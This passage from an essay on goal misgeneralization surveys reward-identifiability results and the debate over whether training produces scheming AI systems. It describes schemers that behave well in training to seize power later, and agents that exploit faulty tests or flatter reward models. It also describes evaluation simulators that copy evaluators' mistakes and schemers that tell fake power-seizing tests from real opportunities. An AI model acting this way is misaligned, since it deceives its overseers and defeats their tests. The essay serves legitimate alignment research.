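The two sides disagree more about gradient descent. Skalse considers it similar enough to Bayesian sampling that the difference isn't a serious objection. Murfet thinks the gap is larger and told AXRP that it is unlikely to close soon. The experiments on transformers and mazes show that training can resemble the Bayesian process, but they don't establish how training steps correspond to samples, so a crossing at 54,500 samples can't be converted into a number of training steps.

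### Does the formula apply to large networks?

The free energy formula becomes exact as the number of samples goes to infinity while the network stays the same size. Skalse objects that generalization from unlimited data was never a mystery. Murfet answers that how much data the formula needs is an empirical question, and that the formula worked surprisingly well in small networks with modest amounts of data.

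*SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* objects that, in the worst case, the number of samples needed to guarantee the prediction of singular learning theory (SLT) grows exponentially with some power of the number of parameters. The theory also treats a direction as free only if the loss stays exactly constant along it, so a direction in which the loss rises very slightly counts as fully constrained once there are enough data.

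The essay considers a network that has to reproduce a matrix by multiplying two smaller ones. The matrix's singular values measure how strongly it stretches space in different directions. The theory gives a clear answer if some of these values are exactly zero and the others are much larger. In trained networks, they typically decrease gradually from largest to smallest, with no gap. The essay argues that the predicted free energy is then wrong even as a first approximation.

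This also affects ties. If a ledge appears once in a billion levels, the losses of the coin and the wall differ slightly. For any realistic amount of data, the posterior would behave almost as if they were equal, but in the limit of infinite data it would favour the coin. A forecast has to use the amount of data the agent actually gets, because the limit alone can be misleading. According to the essay, measurements of λ are still valuable because they can reveal changes in a network even where the theory of singularities doesn't explain them.

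### What a forecast about the ledge would need

In singular learning theory, the expected generalization error of a Bayesian learner that averages over its posterior is approximately the lowest error the model can achieve plus λ/n. Watanabe defines this error on the distribution that produced the data, so the formula, like a PAC guarantee, does not determine how the agent behaves on ledges.

The coefficient has the same limitation. If a parameter affects the agent only when the coin is on a ledge, changing it doesn't affect the training loss, so it adds nothing to λ. A single valley of settings that are perfect on the training data might even contain both networks that seek the coin and networks that seek the wall. The theory could show where in that valley the posterior concentrates, but the designers would still have to test networks from that region on ledge levels.

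Researchers could test this by training some agents with ledges until they reliably go to the coin and others without ledges until they go to the wall. Both kinds would do equally well on ordinary levels. The researchers would then estimate each agent's λ on ordinary levels alone and predict that new agents trained only on those levels will mostly learn the goal with the lower λ.

Elliott and colleagues did part of what this requires. They point out that one can compare agents trained on different mixtures of levels by estimating λ on a single fixed mixture. But their argument requires that mixture to include some levels with randomly placed cheese. If the cheese is always in the corner, more policies are optimal, and the comparison changes meaning.

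The estimates of λ would also have to be accurate. Murfet told AXRP that they were close to the true values in deep linear networks (a simplified kind of neural network) with up to 100 million parameters. For language models, nobody knows the true values, so Murfet trusts changes in λ during training more than the estimated values themselves, but comparing two separately trained agents relies on those values. It is also harder to predict which of two solutions training will reach when they are far apart in parameter space, because the answer depends on the whole path training takes.

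Researchers have begun to study changes in the data directly. Watanabe mentions work that extends the theory's generalization error to covariate shift, although the impossibility results showed that assuming covariate shift isn't enough to settle the coin game. Elliott and colleagues describe two newer tools from supervised learning and propose using them for agents. Susceptibilities measure how the posterior responds to a very small change in the training distribution. Patterning uses these measurements to choose changes to the training distribution that make a desired behaviour more likely.

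In the coin game, researchers could calculate how the posterior would shift if a tiny share of the levels had ledges. This might show how many such levels it would take to change the agent's goal. The calculation would require examples of ledge levels and the correct reward on them.

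## Why the same behaviour can be read as many goals

Even if the designers could predict from the training data exactly what a trained agent will do in every level the generator produces, that behaviour would not be enough to identify its goal. An agent that runs right in every training level may be going to the coin, going to the wall or just moving right. Watching it on a ledge level would remove some of this ambiguity, but some would remain even if the designers knew what the agent would do in every possible situation.

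### Inferring a reward from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning reverses the usual process of producing a policy from a reward. It starts from a policy and looks for the reward that the policy maximizes. Ng and Russell (2000) developed methods for this in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, beginning by working out which rewards make a given policy optimal.

Suppose each state earns a reward R, and each step into the future multiplies a reward's worth by a discount factor γ. The value of a state is the total discounted reward the agent can expect from there. A policy is optimal if no other action ever leads, on average, to more valuable states. Course slides from Brown University (2024) write this condition, for every action a, as

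(P_a − P_π)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≤ 0

P_π and P_a hold the probabilities of moving from one state to another under the policy and under action a. I is the identity matrix, and (I − γP_π)⁻¹R gives the value of every state. If R is zero everywhere, the left side is zero for any policy, so an agent that runs to the wall, one that stands still and one that jumps into every pit are all optimal.

Ng and Russell call this problem degeneracy. Their remedy is to choose a reward under which the observed policy outperforms other policies by as much as possible. This excludes a reward of zero everywhere, but it is a heuristic and may not select the true reward.

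### What unlimited data can reveal

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out how much ambiguity about the reward remains with unlimited data. If an agent takes only the best actions, and takes each of them some of the time, its policy shows which actions are best in each state and nothing else about the reward. An agent rewarded 1 for reaching a coin can therefore have the same policy as an agent rewarded 100.

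An agent that makes mistakes can reveal more about its goals than a perfect agent. A Boltzmann-rational agent chooses each action with a probability proportional to e^(β × value), where the value is the reward it can expect after that action and β measures how reliably it chooses well. With β = 1, the agent goes to the coin about 73 percent of the time if the coin is worth 1 more to it than the wall, and about 88 percent of the time if the coin is worth 2 more. A perfect agent would go to the coin every time in both cases.

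Even so, some changes to the reward have no effect on a Boltzmann-rational policy. One is potential shaping, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′. Φ assigns a number to every state and is zero where the game ends. Along any complete route, the added terms cancel, leaving only −Φ of the starting state, which the agent can't influence. A reward for the coin alone therefore produces the same policy as a reward for the coin plus progress bonuses of this form.

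We can also redistribute reward among the possible results of an action without changing the average. If a jump succeeds half the time, a reward of 1 for every jump is equivalent to a reward of 2 for success and 0 for failure. A result that never occurs can have any reward.

This ambiguity is often harmless, because most kinds of data are good enough if the designers only need an optimal policy for the same environment. But suppose a jump always succeeds in training and earns 1, while in deployment it fails one time in ten. The training data fit a reward of −19 for failure, which makes the average reward for jumping in deployment −1. They also fit a reward of 41 for failure, which makes the average 5. Skalse and colleagues proved that if the reward depends on the resulting state and the data don't rule out redistribution, the average inferred reward can take any value wherever the results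 of actions have changed. They also note that if deployment mostly involves states that training never reached, such as ledges, the inferred reward will depend mostly on the learning algorithm's inductive bias.

Observing an agent under different conditions can help identify its reward. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch show that if an agent keeps some randomness in its choices, observing it under two discount factors, or in two environments that respond differently enough to its actions, determines its reward up to a constant. A second discount factor helps because the additions from potential shaping cancel only if they use the same γ as the agent. This result assumes the observer already knows how the agent turns rewards into actions.

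### Splitting behaviour into a planner and a reward

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, dropped the assumption that the agent is rational. They wrote with humans in mind, who depart from rationality in systematic ways, but their formal argument applies to any agent. A planner p is a function that takes a reward R and returns a policy, so it includes all the agent's skills and biases. Explaining a policy π means finding a planner and a reward such that p(R) = π. They assume the observer already knows π in full, so watching the agent for longer adds no information.

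Without further assumptions, a human's behaviour is compatible with any reward. For any reward R, a planner that ignores R and always returns the human's policy π fits the behaviour. This could be serious for a machine that tries to serve the human, because whatever policy the machine follows, its regret is at least half of the largest possible under some reward that fits the human's behaviour.

The table lists six ways to split the policy of an agent that runs to the wall in every level, including those with ledges. Armstrong and Mindermann call the first three degenerate pairs.

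| Planner | Reward | Result by this reward |
|---|---|---|
| Returns this policy whatever the reward | Always 0 | Best possible |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for the action this policy takes, 0 for others | Best possible |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for the action this policy takes, 0 for others | Worst possible |
| Plans well | 1 for reaching the wall | Best possible |
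| Plans for the lowest total reward | −1 for reaching the wall | Worst possible |
| Plans well but overlooks coins on ledges | 1 for touching the coin | Misses every coin on a ledge |

All six give the same policy, so they predict the same behaviour at every ledge. The difference matters if something later changes the planner but not the reward. For example, if further training helped the agent detect coins, the one in the last row would start climbing to them, while the one in the fourth row would still run to the wall. Trinh and colleagues' CoinRun agent, whose features appeared not to capture the coin, could fit either description.

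### Why a simplicity prior may not help

The obvious response is to prefer simple pairs. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by its Kolmogorov complexity and argue as follows:

1. Take the simplest pair that fits the behaviour.
2. A short extra program applies its planner to its reward, which gives the policy π.
3. Another short program turns π into a degenerate pair, for example by building a planner that ignores its input and returns π.
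4. The degenerate pair is therefore at most c bits longer than the simplest pair, where c is the combined length of the extra programs.

A short program can also reverse the sign of both the planner and the reward, and running it twice restores the original pair. So "plans well, for the wall" and "plans badly, against the wall" differ in complexity by at most a few bits, although the goals are opposites.

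These results hold in any language that can express such operations briefly, though Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that one can design a language in which the intended pair is by far the shortest. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't solve the problem, because degenerate pairs can run almost as fast as the policy itself.

Even a small difference in bits can matter a lot. If the intended pair were the simplest and the degenerate ones were 20 bits longer, a simplicity prior would favour the intended pair by about a million to one. The pessimistic conclusion therefore also requires that the intended pair be well above the minimum complexity, which Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture.

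Armstrong and Mindermann conclude from evidence about human judgement that choosing a reasonable pair of a planner and reward function requires a lot of information that isn't in the policy. In one experiment, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A reasonable account of human planning would have to specify the size of every such bias. People also disagree about which choices are rational, and the same person may give different answers when the order of the questions changes.

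The conjecture is plausible for humans but less clear for a trained agent. If a network plans for a reward, the shortest description of its policy may be that planner and that reward, in which case the intended pair would have close to the minimum description length. The conjecture is more likely to hold if the network's behaviour comes from a collection of habits that no simple planner and reward would produce.

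### Adding assumptions or other evidence

Armstrong and Mindermann propose adding normative assumptions about which rewards are likely or what counts as roughly rational behaviour. An observer can't derive these assumptions from behaviour alone. People evidently share some of them, since they often agree about what someone else wants and when that person is making a mistake. Assuming that humans are rational apart from random noise is too strong, because many of their errors are systematic, while a preference for simplicity alone is too weak. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that something in between will be enough.

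Observing behaviour in more environments helps to identify the goal when the planner is known, but it would not be enough when the planner is unknown. The policy π can already cover every environment, and every row of the table reproduces π exactly.

Evidence from inside the agent might identify its goal better than behaviour alone. In one example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a strong hand that only one unlikely hand could beat. Bob has been betting confidently, and Alice calls instead of folding. She may want to win the money and think her cards are good enough. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want him to win, and infer from his confidence that he will. These two rewards are opposites, but they lead to the same action.

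An observer who could read Alice's algorithm might see whether she calls when her estimated chance of winning is above one half or when it is below. This would settle the question only if the quantity in her algorithm represented her chance of winning. Researchers who look for a goal inside a neural network face the same difficulty, since the network's internal quantities aren't labelled with what they represent.

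### Goal-environment ambiguity

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) defines a more limited ambiguity, which disappears if the developers can observe the agent in the right situation. Friedl, Ward and colleagues ask how to train a system to report its beliefs honestly, even about things its developers can't check. They represent the environment as a causal influence diagram, a graph showing which variables affect which others, including the agent's decisions and the utility it receives.

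Let U be the training objective and Ũ another objective. They define two conditions, which in slightly simplified form are:

- **Goal-environment ambiguity:** on every training distribution, U and Ũ have the same set of optimal policies.
- **Substantial divergence:** on some distribution, every policy that is optimal for Ũ does very badly by U.

The paper proves that if both conditions hold, and training may return any agent that is optimal on the training distributions, then training may return an agent whose goal misgeneralizes. The proof considers an agent that is optimal for Ũ everywhere. Training may return this agent because it is also optimal for U in training, but the divergence means it does very badly by U elsewhere.

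The coin game doesn't quite meet the definition of ambiguity, because a figure that touches the coin and stops just short of the wall is optimal for the coin but not for the wall. But the proof only requires that every policy optimal for Ũ in training is also optimal for U. The coin game satisfies this condition, which Abdel Sadek and colleagues use to define a non-distinguishing level.

The paper's main theorem applies this result to honesty. Suppose an engineer labels pieces of code as correct or incorrect, and a system earns a reward for giving the same label. The engineer makes no mistakes in training but would miss subtle faults in harder code. "Give the true label" and "give the label the engineer would give" are then both optimal in training. If training does not favour one capable agent over another, it may produce an evaluation simulator, which predicts the engineer's judgement,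 instead of an honest agent.

In a companion theorem, the evaluator makes predictable mistakes during training. Every fully capable agent is then an evaluation simulator, because copying the mistakes earns more reward than telling the truth. This theorem requires stronger assumptions, including that the agent makes a single decision, which affects nothing in the environment except its utility.

The framework assumes that the agent and its developers describe the world with the same variables and that questions refer to these variables unambiguously. The most important assumption in the main theorem is indifference. Training is indifferent between two agents if, as far as the developers know, it could produce either, even if one is far more likely. A process that produced an honest agent 99.9 percent of the time could therefore still be indifferent. The theorem rules out certainty that the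 agent is honest but not a high probability of it, and estimating that probability would require a theory of inductive bias. The theorem also applies only to feedback that depends on behaviour. Friedl and colleagues suggest using interpretability methods, which examine a network's internal workings, to provide feedback that does not.

### Are goals inside the network?

Looking for a goal inside a network assumes that there is one to find. Belrose and Pope (2024) reject this assumption in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, while arguing against predictions that AI systems will scheme against people. They define "goal realism" as the view that goals are more fundamental than behaviour and explain it. In one version, a network has a slot that contains its goal and a separate engine that pursues whatever is in the slot. Belrose and Pope prefer goal reductionism, the view that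 a network learns many heuristics that different situations activate, and that a goal is a compact description people give of the resulting behaviour.

One argument against a separate goal slot is that it would be inefficient. An engine that could serve any goal would have to keep information that is useless for the current one, and it could not take shortcuts suited to a particular task. Training a whole network for one task generally works better than assembling it from reusable parts, so training probably won't produce such a slot.

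They also argue that a system's explicit internal objective need not match the goal that best describes its behaviour. In their example, a hospital system uses a language model to propose several plans for an operation and a classifier to estimate the risk that each will lead to a malpractice lawsuit, then chooses the plan with the lowest estimate. Given more plans to choose from, the system might pick ones that exploit errors in the classifier, such as cleaning the operating room constantly and never operating, rather than find cleverer ways to avoid lawsuits.

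Belrose and Pope's third argument uses the philosopher Jerry Fodor's example of a frog that eats flies. Where most small black dots are flies, snapping at dots feeds the frog as well as snapping at flies does, so natural selection can't favour one aim over the other. Fodor took this as an objection to the theory of natural selection. Belrose and Pope think he was wrong to assume that the frog has a precise inner aim at all. Evolution and training only need to produce systems that behave correctly in the situations they are likely to encounter.

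This doesn't help predict behaviour in unlikely situations. A frog will either snap at a black dot that isn't a fly or ignore it, and an agent that reaches a ledge will either climb or run past, whether or not anything inside it counts as a goal. Belrose and Pope acknowledge that it is an open question which learned patterns of behaviour will dominate off-distribution.

Joe Carlsmith, whose report on scheming the essay criticizes, objected in the comments that explicit goals clearly help to explain what humans do. Someone who buys a ticket to New York mentally represents both going there and how the ticket will help. If AI systems come to plan in a similar way, treating their goals as mere descriptions of behaviour would omit the representations that help to explain it.

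Another commenter pointed out that reductionism doesn't require reducing goals to behaviour, because they could be reduced to an internal mechanism instead. The commenter added that evolution shaped whole organisms and still produced very modular ones, so end-to-end training might produce separable parts too. One of the essay's authors replied that modularity is too vague a concept to be useful. The author also argued that it is more reasonable to explain AI systems through behaviour than humans, because reinforcement learning algorithms directly make some actions more probable and others less.

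The CoinRun agent provides some evidence for each side. It walked past the spot that its critic rated highest, so this internal measure of value failed to predict its behaviour, as Belrose and Pope would expect. But the critic's ratings were real features of the network, and the researchers could measure them without waiting for the agent to act.

### What each view leaves to predict

If goals are descriptions of behaviour, someone who could predict everything an agent does would have nothing more to learn about its goal. Belrose and Pope argue that changing an agent's goal would have no practical consequences if its behaviour stayed the same in every possible situation. On this view, statistical learning theory and Bayesian induction both have the right subject, because both can treat a hypothesis as a rule from situations to actions. Choosing between the rows of a table like Armstrong and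 Mindermann's would be a matter of convenience, unless the possible situations include further training that changes the planner.

If goals are mechanisms inside the network, two networks with the same policy can have different goals. Statistical learning theory can't distinguish them by their errors, which are identical. Bayesian induction can treat them as different hypotheses, but telling them apart requires evidence other than the networks' present behaviour, such as measurements of their internal features or the effects of further training.

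The two views can also lead to different forecasts. Suppose the levels contain stone ledges and moving platforms, and the odds are 16 to 1 that the agent will run past a coin on either. The designers then see it climb to a coin on a stone ledge. If a single representation of the goal controls the agent in both places, the probability that it will also climb to a coin on a moving platform rises from 6 percent to nearly 100 percent. If unrelated heuristics control it, the probability stays at 6 percent, and the designers have to test each kind of situation separately. Many networks may fall in between, and designers could estimate where by checking how well an agent's choice in one new situation predicts its choice in another.

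## Arguments from counting and simplicity about which goals training produces

Suppose an agent in the coin game cares about neither the coin nor the wall, but understands that its designers are training it and will use it only if it collects coins. It might collect every coin, including those on ledges in the designers' tests, so that it can pursue something else later. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) calls a system a schemer if it performs well in training as part of a strategy to gain power later, for itself or other AI systems. The arguments that training may well produce schemers are the best-known use of Bayesian reasoning about learned goals, and they depend heavily on the choice of prior.

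### The counting argument

Carlsmith considers systems that pursue goals coherently and understand their own situation, including how training works. Four kinds of system could then earn high reward. One pursues exactly what the designers reward, such as gold coins in the current episode. Another pursues a proxy that nearly always coincides with it, and a third wants the reward itself. The fourth is the schemer, whose goal extends beyond the episode and which earns reward as a means to that goal. The counting argument has four steps:

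1. The three kinds of non-schemer need fairly specific goals to earn high reward.
2. A schemer can have almost any goal that extends beyond the episode, such as maximizing paperclips, staples or happiness over all time.
3. In this sense, more schemers than non-schemers would earn high reward.
4. Other things being equal, we should therefore expect training to produce a schemer.

The second step assumes that doing well in training is a good way to gain power. Carlsmith is unsure about this, because training might keep changing the system's goals even while the system cooperates, or the system might have little chance of gaining power later.

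What Carlsmith calls the strict form of the argument assumes that training is about equally likely to produce each individual system that earns high reward, so the fourth step follows directly from the third. Carlsmith doesn't rely on this form, because counts can be a poor guide when something selects among the options. People build cars, for example, even though most arrangements of car parts aren't cars. Even if schemer-like goals outnumbered the others by 2^100 to 1, a process that halves the remaining options at each step could overcome that ratio in 100 steps, and large training runs have many more steps. But something in training would have to favour non-schemers, since both kinds of system earn high reward.

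The more modest, hazy form of the argument is that there seem to be many ways for a system to become a schemer and still earn high reward, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless there is a strong reason to think training will avoid it. Carlsmith calls this argument "unprincipled and informal" but finds it more persuasive than the strict one. After also weighing other considerations, Carlsmith puts the probability of scheming at about 25 percent for a system of this kind that is somewhat better than humans and trained with standard methods on varied, long tasks.

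### The simplicity argument

A related argument compares how much information it takes to specify each kind of system. Evan Hubinger's *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022) illustrates it with three people who follow the Bible. Christ shares God's aims, Luther studies the Bible and does what it says, and Pascal obeys because disobedience would be punished. There is only one way to be Christ and a few ways to be Luther, but Pascal could have any long-term goal.

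Hubinger then divides a trained system into a model of the world, a method of searching for good actions, and an objective. If training is demanding enough, all three kinds of system need about the same world model and search method, so they differ mainly in their objectives. A Christ-like system must contain the whole training objective, and a Luther-like one must contain something that points to it. A schemer needs only the simplest long-term goal available, so its advantage grows with the complexity of the training objective.

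However, a schemer is slower because it has to work out how earning reward serves its goal. Hubinger therefore expects a bias towards fast computation to make scheming less likely.

Carlsmith estimates that the schemer's advantage in simplicity is tiny. Every system in the comparison needs concepts such as honesty and reward to understand its training, so a schemer saves only the bits needed to select one of these concepts as its goal. If a system has 2^50 concepts, 50 bits are enough to identify any of them. At one parameter per bit, the saving is at most about 50 parameters out of a trillion.

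Whether 50 bits matter depends on why training would favour simplicity. If simplicity helps only by freeing parameters for other uses, 50 parameters are negligible. But if training follows a prior that halves with every extra bit, a goal that is 50 bits simpler is favoured by about a quadrillion to one. The experiments on small networks found a bias towards simple functions, but they don't show that such a prior applies to goals inside a large model.

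If training strongly favours simple goals, and "maximize hydrogen" happened to be the simplest long-term goal, then training a system to get gold coins should produce a system with that goal. Carlsmith is sceptical of such predictions and finds it more natural to expect goals related to the training.

### The overfitting objection

Belrose and Pope object that the same kind of counting would predict that neural networks never generalize. A network that generalizes has to implement a fairly specific function, while one that overfits can do almost anything on new inputs. There are therefore more possible networks that overfit, so the counting argument would lead us to expect training to produce one of them.

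In one example, networks learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 problems. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible sums, so 19,999^99,999,008 functions fit the training data. Nearly all of these functions get only about one in 20,000 of the other problems right, but the trained networks generalized to new problems.

This happens even though networks are able to overfit. Tom Goldstein and colleagues trained networks to do badly on new examples, and found some that fitted the training data almost perfectly but did no better than chance on a test set. These networks were often close in parameter space to the ones that ordinary training finds.

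Belrose and Pope object that counting arguments rely on the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probabilities to outcomes when there is no reason to favour any of them. These probabilities depend on how one divides up the outcomes. For example, dividing them into "it happens" and "it doesn't" gives every event a probability of one half. Belrose and Pope apply the same criticism to the hazy counting argument and put the probability that scheming will emerge spontaneously at perhaps 0.1 percent or less.

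Carlsmith replied in the discussion below their essay with an example. Bob went to a restaurant in a city with 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican ones and one Indian one. Knowing nothing else, we should think it fairly likely that he chose a Chinese one. Suppose we then learn that Bob played golf last week, although the city has ten times as many cinemas as golf courses. Counting venues would have led us to expect a cinema visit instead, but we learn little from that error about his taste in food.

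Networks' ability to generalize is evidence against scheming only if whatever makes them generalize also disfavours schemers. Belrose and Pope suggest two reasons why it might. The first is that networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs do, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour drastically when it notices a subtle sign that it could succeed. The second is that deep networks behave like collections of shallower ones, which would make the long chains of reasoning involved in scheming hard to implement. The second reason is weaker for systems that write out their reasoning, because the chain doesn't have to fit into one pass through the network. Carlsmith agrees that good evidence of this kind would matter more than any counting argument.

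### Counting programs instead of functions

In the same discussion, Hubinger argued that Belrose and Pope should instead have counted programs and given shorter ones more weight, as Solomonoff induction does.

Suppose some data points lie on a line. A program that computes the line might take 50 bits, while one that memorizes the points might take 100. The memorizing program can be extended to specify any behaviour on new inputs, but all its extensions share the weight of its first 100 bits. Together they have a weight of 2^(−100), compared with 2^(−50) for the line. This way of counting therefore favours generalization by a factor of about a quadrillion.

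Hubinger argued that the same method can still favour schemers. Suppose the intended goal takes 20 bits to specify. A schemer's goal takes 12 bits to specify that it is long-term and another 15 to specify which long-term goal it is. Each particular schemer therefore takes 27 bits and is 1/128 as probable as the system with the intended goal. But if every choice of the last 15 bits gives a schemer, the schemers together have a weight of 2^(−12), which makes them 256 times as probable as the system with the intended goal.

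These numbers are invented, and the result depends on how many long-term goals would lead to scheming. If only one in 1,024 is ambitious enough, the combined weight of the schemers falls to 2^(−22), and the intended goal is four times as probable as all of them together. Another participant pointed out that many goals that don't involve scheming, such as "go to the wall", could also earn high reward. Including their weights would reduce the schemers' share further.

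Belrose replied that weighting programs by length is a substantive assumption, not a way of being indifferent between them, and that nothing connects this weighting with neural networks. Alex Turner, another critic of the counting argument, argued that it should count parameter settings instead of functions, since many settings produce the same function. Hubinger agreed that counting functions is a mistake, but said that researchers don't understand parameter space well enough to count parameter settings. Valle Pérez and colleagues did count parameter settings, but their networks computed functions of seven yes-or-no inputs and were far too simple to scheme.

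The strict argument fails. Its third step has no definite meaning until someone chooses a measure, and its fourth assumes that training follows that measure. The first step is also weaker than it looks, because proxies that don't involve scheming may be numerous too. The second step holds if scheming is a good strategy. A wide range of goals could then lead to scheming, which is a reason to take the possibility seriously but doesn't establish how probable it is. The estimates of 25 percent and 0.1 percent differ partly because Carlsmith's already assumes a system that has coherent goals and understands its situation.

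### Arguments about the path of training

Carlsmith also pointed out that Belrose and Pope had addressed only arguments about the finished system. Two others concern how training gets there.

In one scenario, the system acquires a long-term proxy goal before it understands training. Once it does, it earns reward to protect that goal, and training no longer does much to correct it.

In the other, the system comes to understand training while its goal is still imperfect, and gradient descent then changes the goal to a nearby one that earns the maximum reward. Since so many goals could motivate scheming, one of them may be the nearest. For example, "gold coins in this episode" could become "gold coins over all time".

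However, gradient descent changes parameters in small steps, favoring changes that immediately improve the reward. A system that is only partway to becoming a schemer may not earn more reward than before. The intended goal may also be closer to the system's current goal than a schemer's goal is. If a system wants round gold things in the current episode, it may be easier to make it want gold coins in the current episode than to make it want round gold things across all time.

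Both arguments still assume that dangerous goals are common, but neither requires training to draw goals from a uniform distribution. Both also imply that the order of training matters. Designers who correct a system's goals before it understands its situation may avoid a problem that the same corrections would not fix later. An exact Bayesian learner couldn't show this effect, because it reaches the same posterior whatever the order of the data.

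### Is the universal prior malign?

In a 2016 blog post, Paul Christiano argued that the universal prior contains something like schemers. Mark Xu restates the argument in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020), using the case of someone who relies on Solomonoff induction to make an important decision.

1. Some short programs simulate whole universes with simple laws, in which intelligent life could evolve.
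2. The inhabitants could discover that their universe is simple, and infer that the universal prior gives weight to whatever a short program would read from it.
3. If they wanted to influence other universes, they could arrange for the likeliest places to contain accurate predictions of data from those universes.
4. After gaining weight by predicting well, they could make a false prediction when it would benefit them.

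Xu estimates that such a universe might take only 10 to 1,000 bytes to specify. In Conway's Game of Life, for example, a fixed rule switches the cells of a grid on and off. Specifying this rule, a starting pattern and a way of reading the output might take about 16 bytes. The inhabitants could also concentrate on important decisions and on versions of the prior that favour their universe. Xu roughly estimates that this would increase their weight by a factor of a billion to a trillion, or 30 to 40 bits.

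In a program that predicts well and then deceives, the plan to deceive adds no length. The program specifies only a universe, whose inhabitants work out the deception for themselves. Similarly, a schemer's good behaviour in training follows from its goal and its knowledge of the world.

*Response to "What does the universal prior actually look like?"* objects that the inhabitants couldn't observe the output. They wouldn't know which parts of their universe someone was reading, or whether a given action would produce a 0 or a 1, so the best way to keep matching the data would be to carry on as normal. Christiano answered by describing a civilization that discovers its physics is extremely simple in one particular model of computation. Xu suggests that such a civilization could send its predictions through many of the simplest channels at once.

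Others question the role of the universal prior. *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* points out that the prior is uncomputable, so beings inside a computer program couldn't calculate it. David Matolcsi (2024), in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, thinks a more general argument works without the prior. Cole Wyeth (2025), in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, used to think the prior was simply reasoning well, but has partly changed this view. On the earlier view, if a good reasoner should take seriously the possibility that it is in a simulation whose creators may interfere, then so should we, and this is not an attack.

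The argument has little direct bearing on neural networks. Solomonoff induction ignores running time, while a network does a limited amount of computation for each output and can't simulate a universe. Belrose said that if Hubinger's argument required the Solomonoff prior, that would be a reason to reject the prior as a model of deep learning. The argument about Solomonoff induction still shows that a simplicity prior need not favour hypotheses that stay accurate. The bound on Solomonoff induction's total loss doesn't rule this out, because all of the loss it allows can fall on the one prediction that matters.

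### Separating selection from the prior

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) describes an AI system as a collection of cognitive patterns, which are computations that influence its actions. A motivation is a pattern that favours actions predicted to lead to some result. Training strengthens a pattern if the behaviour it causes earns reward. A prediction combines this selection with an implicit prior, rather than starting from a count. The prior covers everything else that makes a pattern more or less likely.

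Their main example is an agent that writes code. Its reward is the number of tests the code passes plus a score from a reward model, a second AI system that rates the code. A pattern that earns reward gains influence over the deployed agent, and that influence can lead to long-term power.

Training then selects most strongly for three kinds of motivation. Reward-seekers pursue the reward that causes their selection. Schemers pursue something that their selection would make possible, such as long-term power. The third kind is a mixture of narrower motivations, such as passing tests and pleasing the reward model, that together produce the highest reward.

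The intended motivation may not be among them. Suppose there are ten tests worth one point each, and one of them wrongly fails correct code. The reward model gives up to five more points, one of which is for comments that flatter the reader. An agent that simply does what the user wants earns 13 points out of 15. The table uses invented prior probabilities, and each extra point multiplies a motivation's odds by 10 under weak selection and by 100 under strong selection.

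| Motivation | Reward | Prior | Weak selection | Strong selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do what the user wants | 13 | 88.4% | 19.6% | 0.3% |
| Pass every test | 14 | 8.8% | 19.6% | 3.1% |
| Pass every test and please the reward model | 15 | 1.8% | 39.2% | 62.3% |
| Get reward | 15 | 0.9% | 19.6% | 31.2% |
| Gain long-term power | 15 | 0.1% | 2.0% | 3.1% |

Strong selection nearly eliminates the intended motivation, but the reward-seeker remains ten times as probable as the schemer because both earn 15 points. If the designers corrected the faulty test and stopped rewarding flattery, all five motivations would earn 14 points, and their probabilities would stay at their prior values.

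The counting and simplicity arguments therefore belong in the prior. Mallen and Shlegeris think that counting makes schemers more likely than reward-seekers. They think a bias towards fast computation makes reward-seekers more likely than schemers, and narrow habits more likely than either. A bias towards simplicity may make reward-seekers and schemers more likely, because each can produce good behaviour everywhere from a single motivation. Pretraining on human text may make the intended motivation more likely. Many current models probably finish training without exploiting all the flaws in their rewards, because they never try the behaviour that would get more reward.

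Designers also test systems before deploying them, which is another form of selection. For example, they could credibly offer an agent high reward for doing something harmful. A reward-seeker would accept and reveal itself, while a schemer would probably refuse because it wants the designers to deploy it. Such tests could therefore remove reward-seekers and leave schemers.

The model is less useful if early accidents determine what an agent later tries. For example, an agent that loses reward a few times for a crude form of cheating may never discover a subtler form that would have worked. Mallen later stressed that the model also leaves out an AI system's own reflection, which might shape its motivations more than training does. Those motivations could also keep changing after deployment, as copies of the system share memories and influence one another.

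### What statistical learning theory adds

Learning theory helps explain why the overfitting objection doesn't settle whether training produces schemers. A network that overfits has low error on its training sample and high error on new cases from the same distribution, whereas a schemer has low error on both for as long as it acts as if it had the intended goal. The success of neural networks on new examples is therefore strong evidence against a uniform prior over functions, but on its own it is almost no evidence for or against schemers.

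A PAC-Bayes bound also covers both kinds of system and, as in the coin game, doesn't give the probability that training produces either. The theory is more informative when the rewards differ. If one test in ten is wrong, the agent that does what the user wants has a higher measured error than one that passes every test. More data from the same source can't make up for the faulty reward, because it makes a learner that minimizes error more likely to reject the intended behaviour. This agrees with the selection part of the behavioural model.

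Designers might try to expose schemers by adding fake opportunities to seize power to the training tasks. The bound for situations that are rare in training then limits how often the system acts on real opportunities, but only if the system can't tell them from the fake ones. A schemer that can tell the difference can behave well in every fake case and still act on a real one. The bound doesn't apply to that schemer because nothing in training looked to it like a real opportunity.

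## Experiments that test predictions of goal generalization

It is easy to explain a trained agent's behavior after seeing it. If the agent in the coin game runs under the ledge, people can say that "go to the wall" was the simpler rule, and if it climbs, they can say that the coin was the more natural target. An experiment tests a theory only if someone fixes the theory's prediction before seeing how the agent behaves off-distribution. CoinRun showed that an agent can learn a proxy goal instead of the intended one, but nobody had forecast which proxy it would learn. A few more recent experiments come closer to testing a forecast.

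### Agents trained to find coloured shapes

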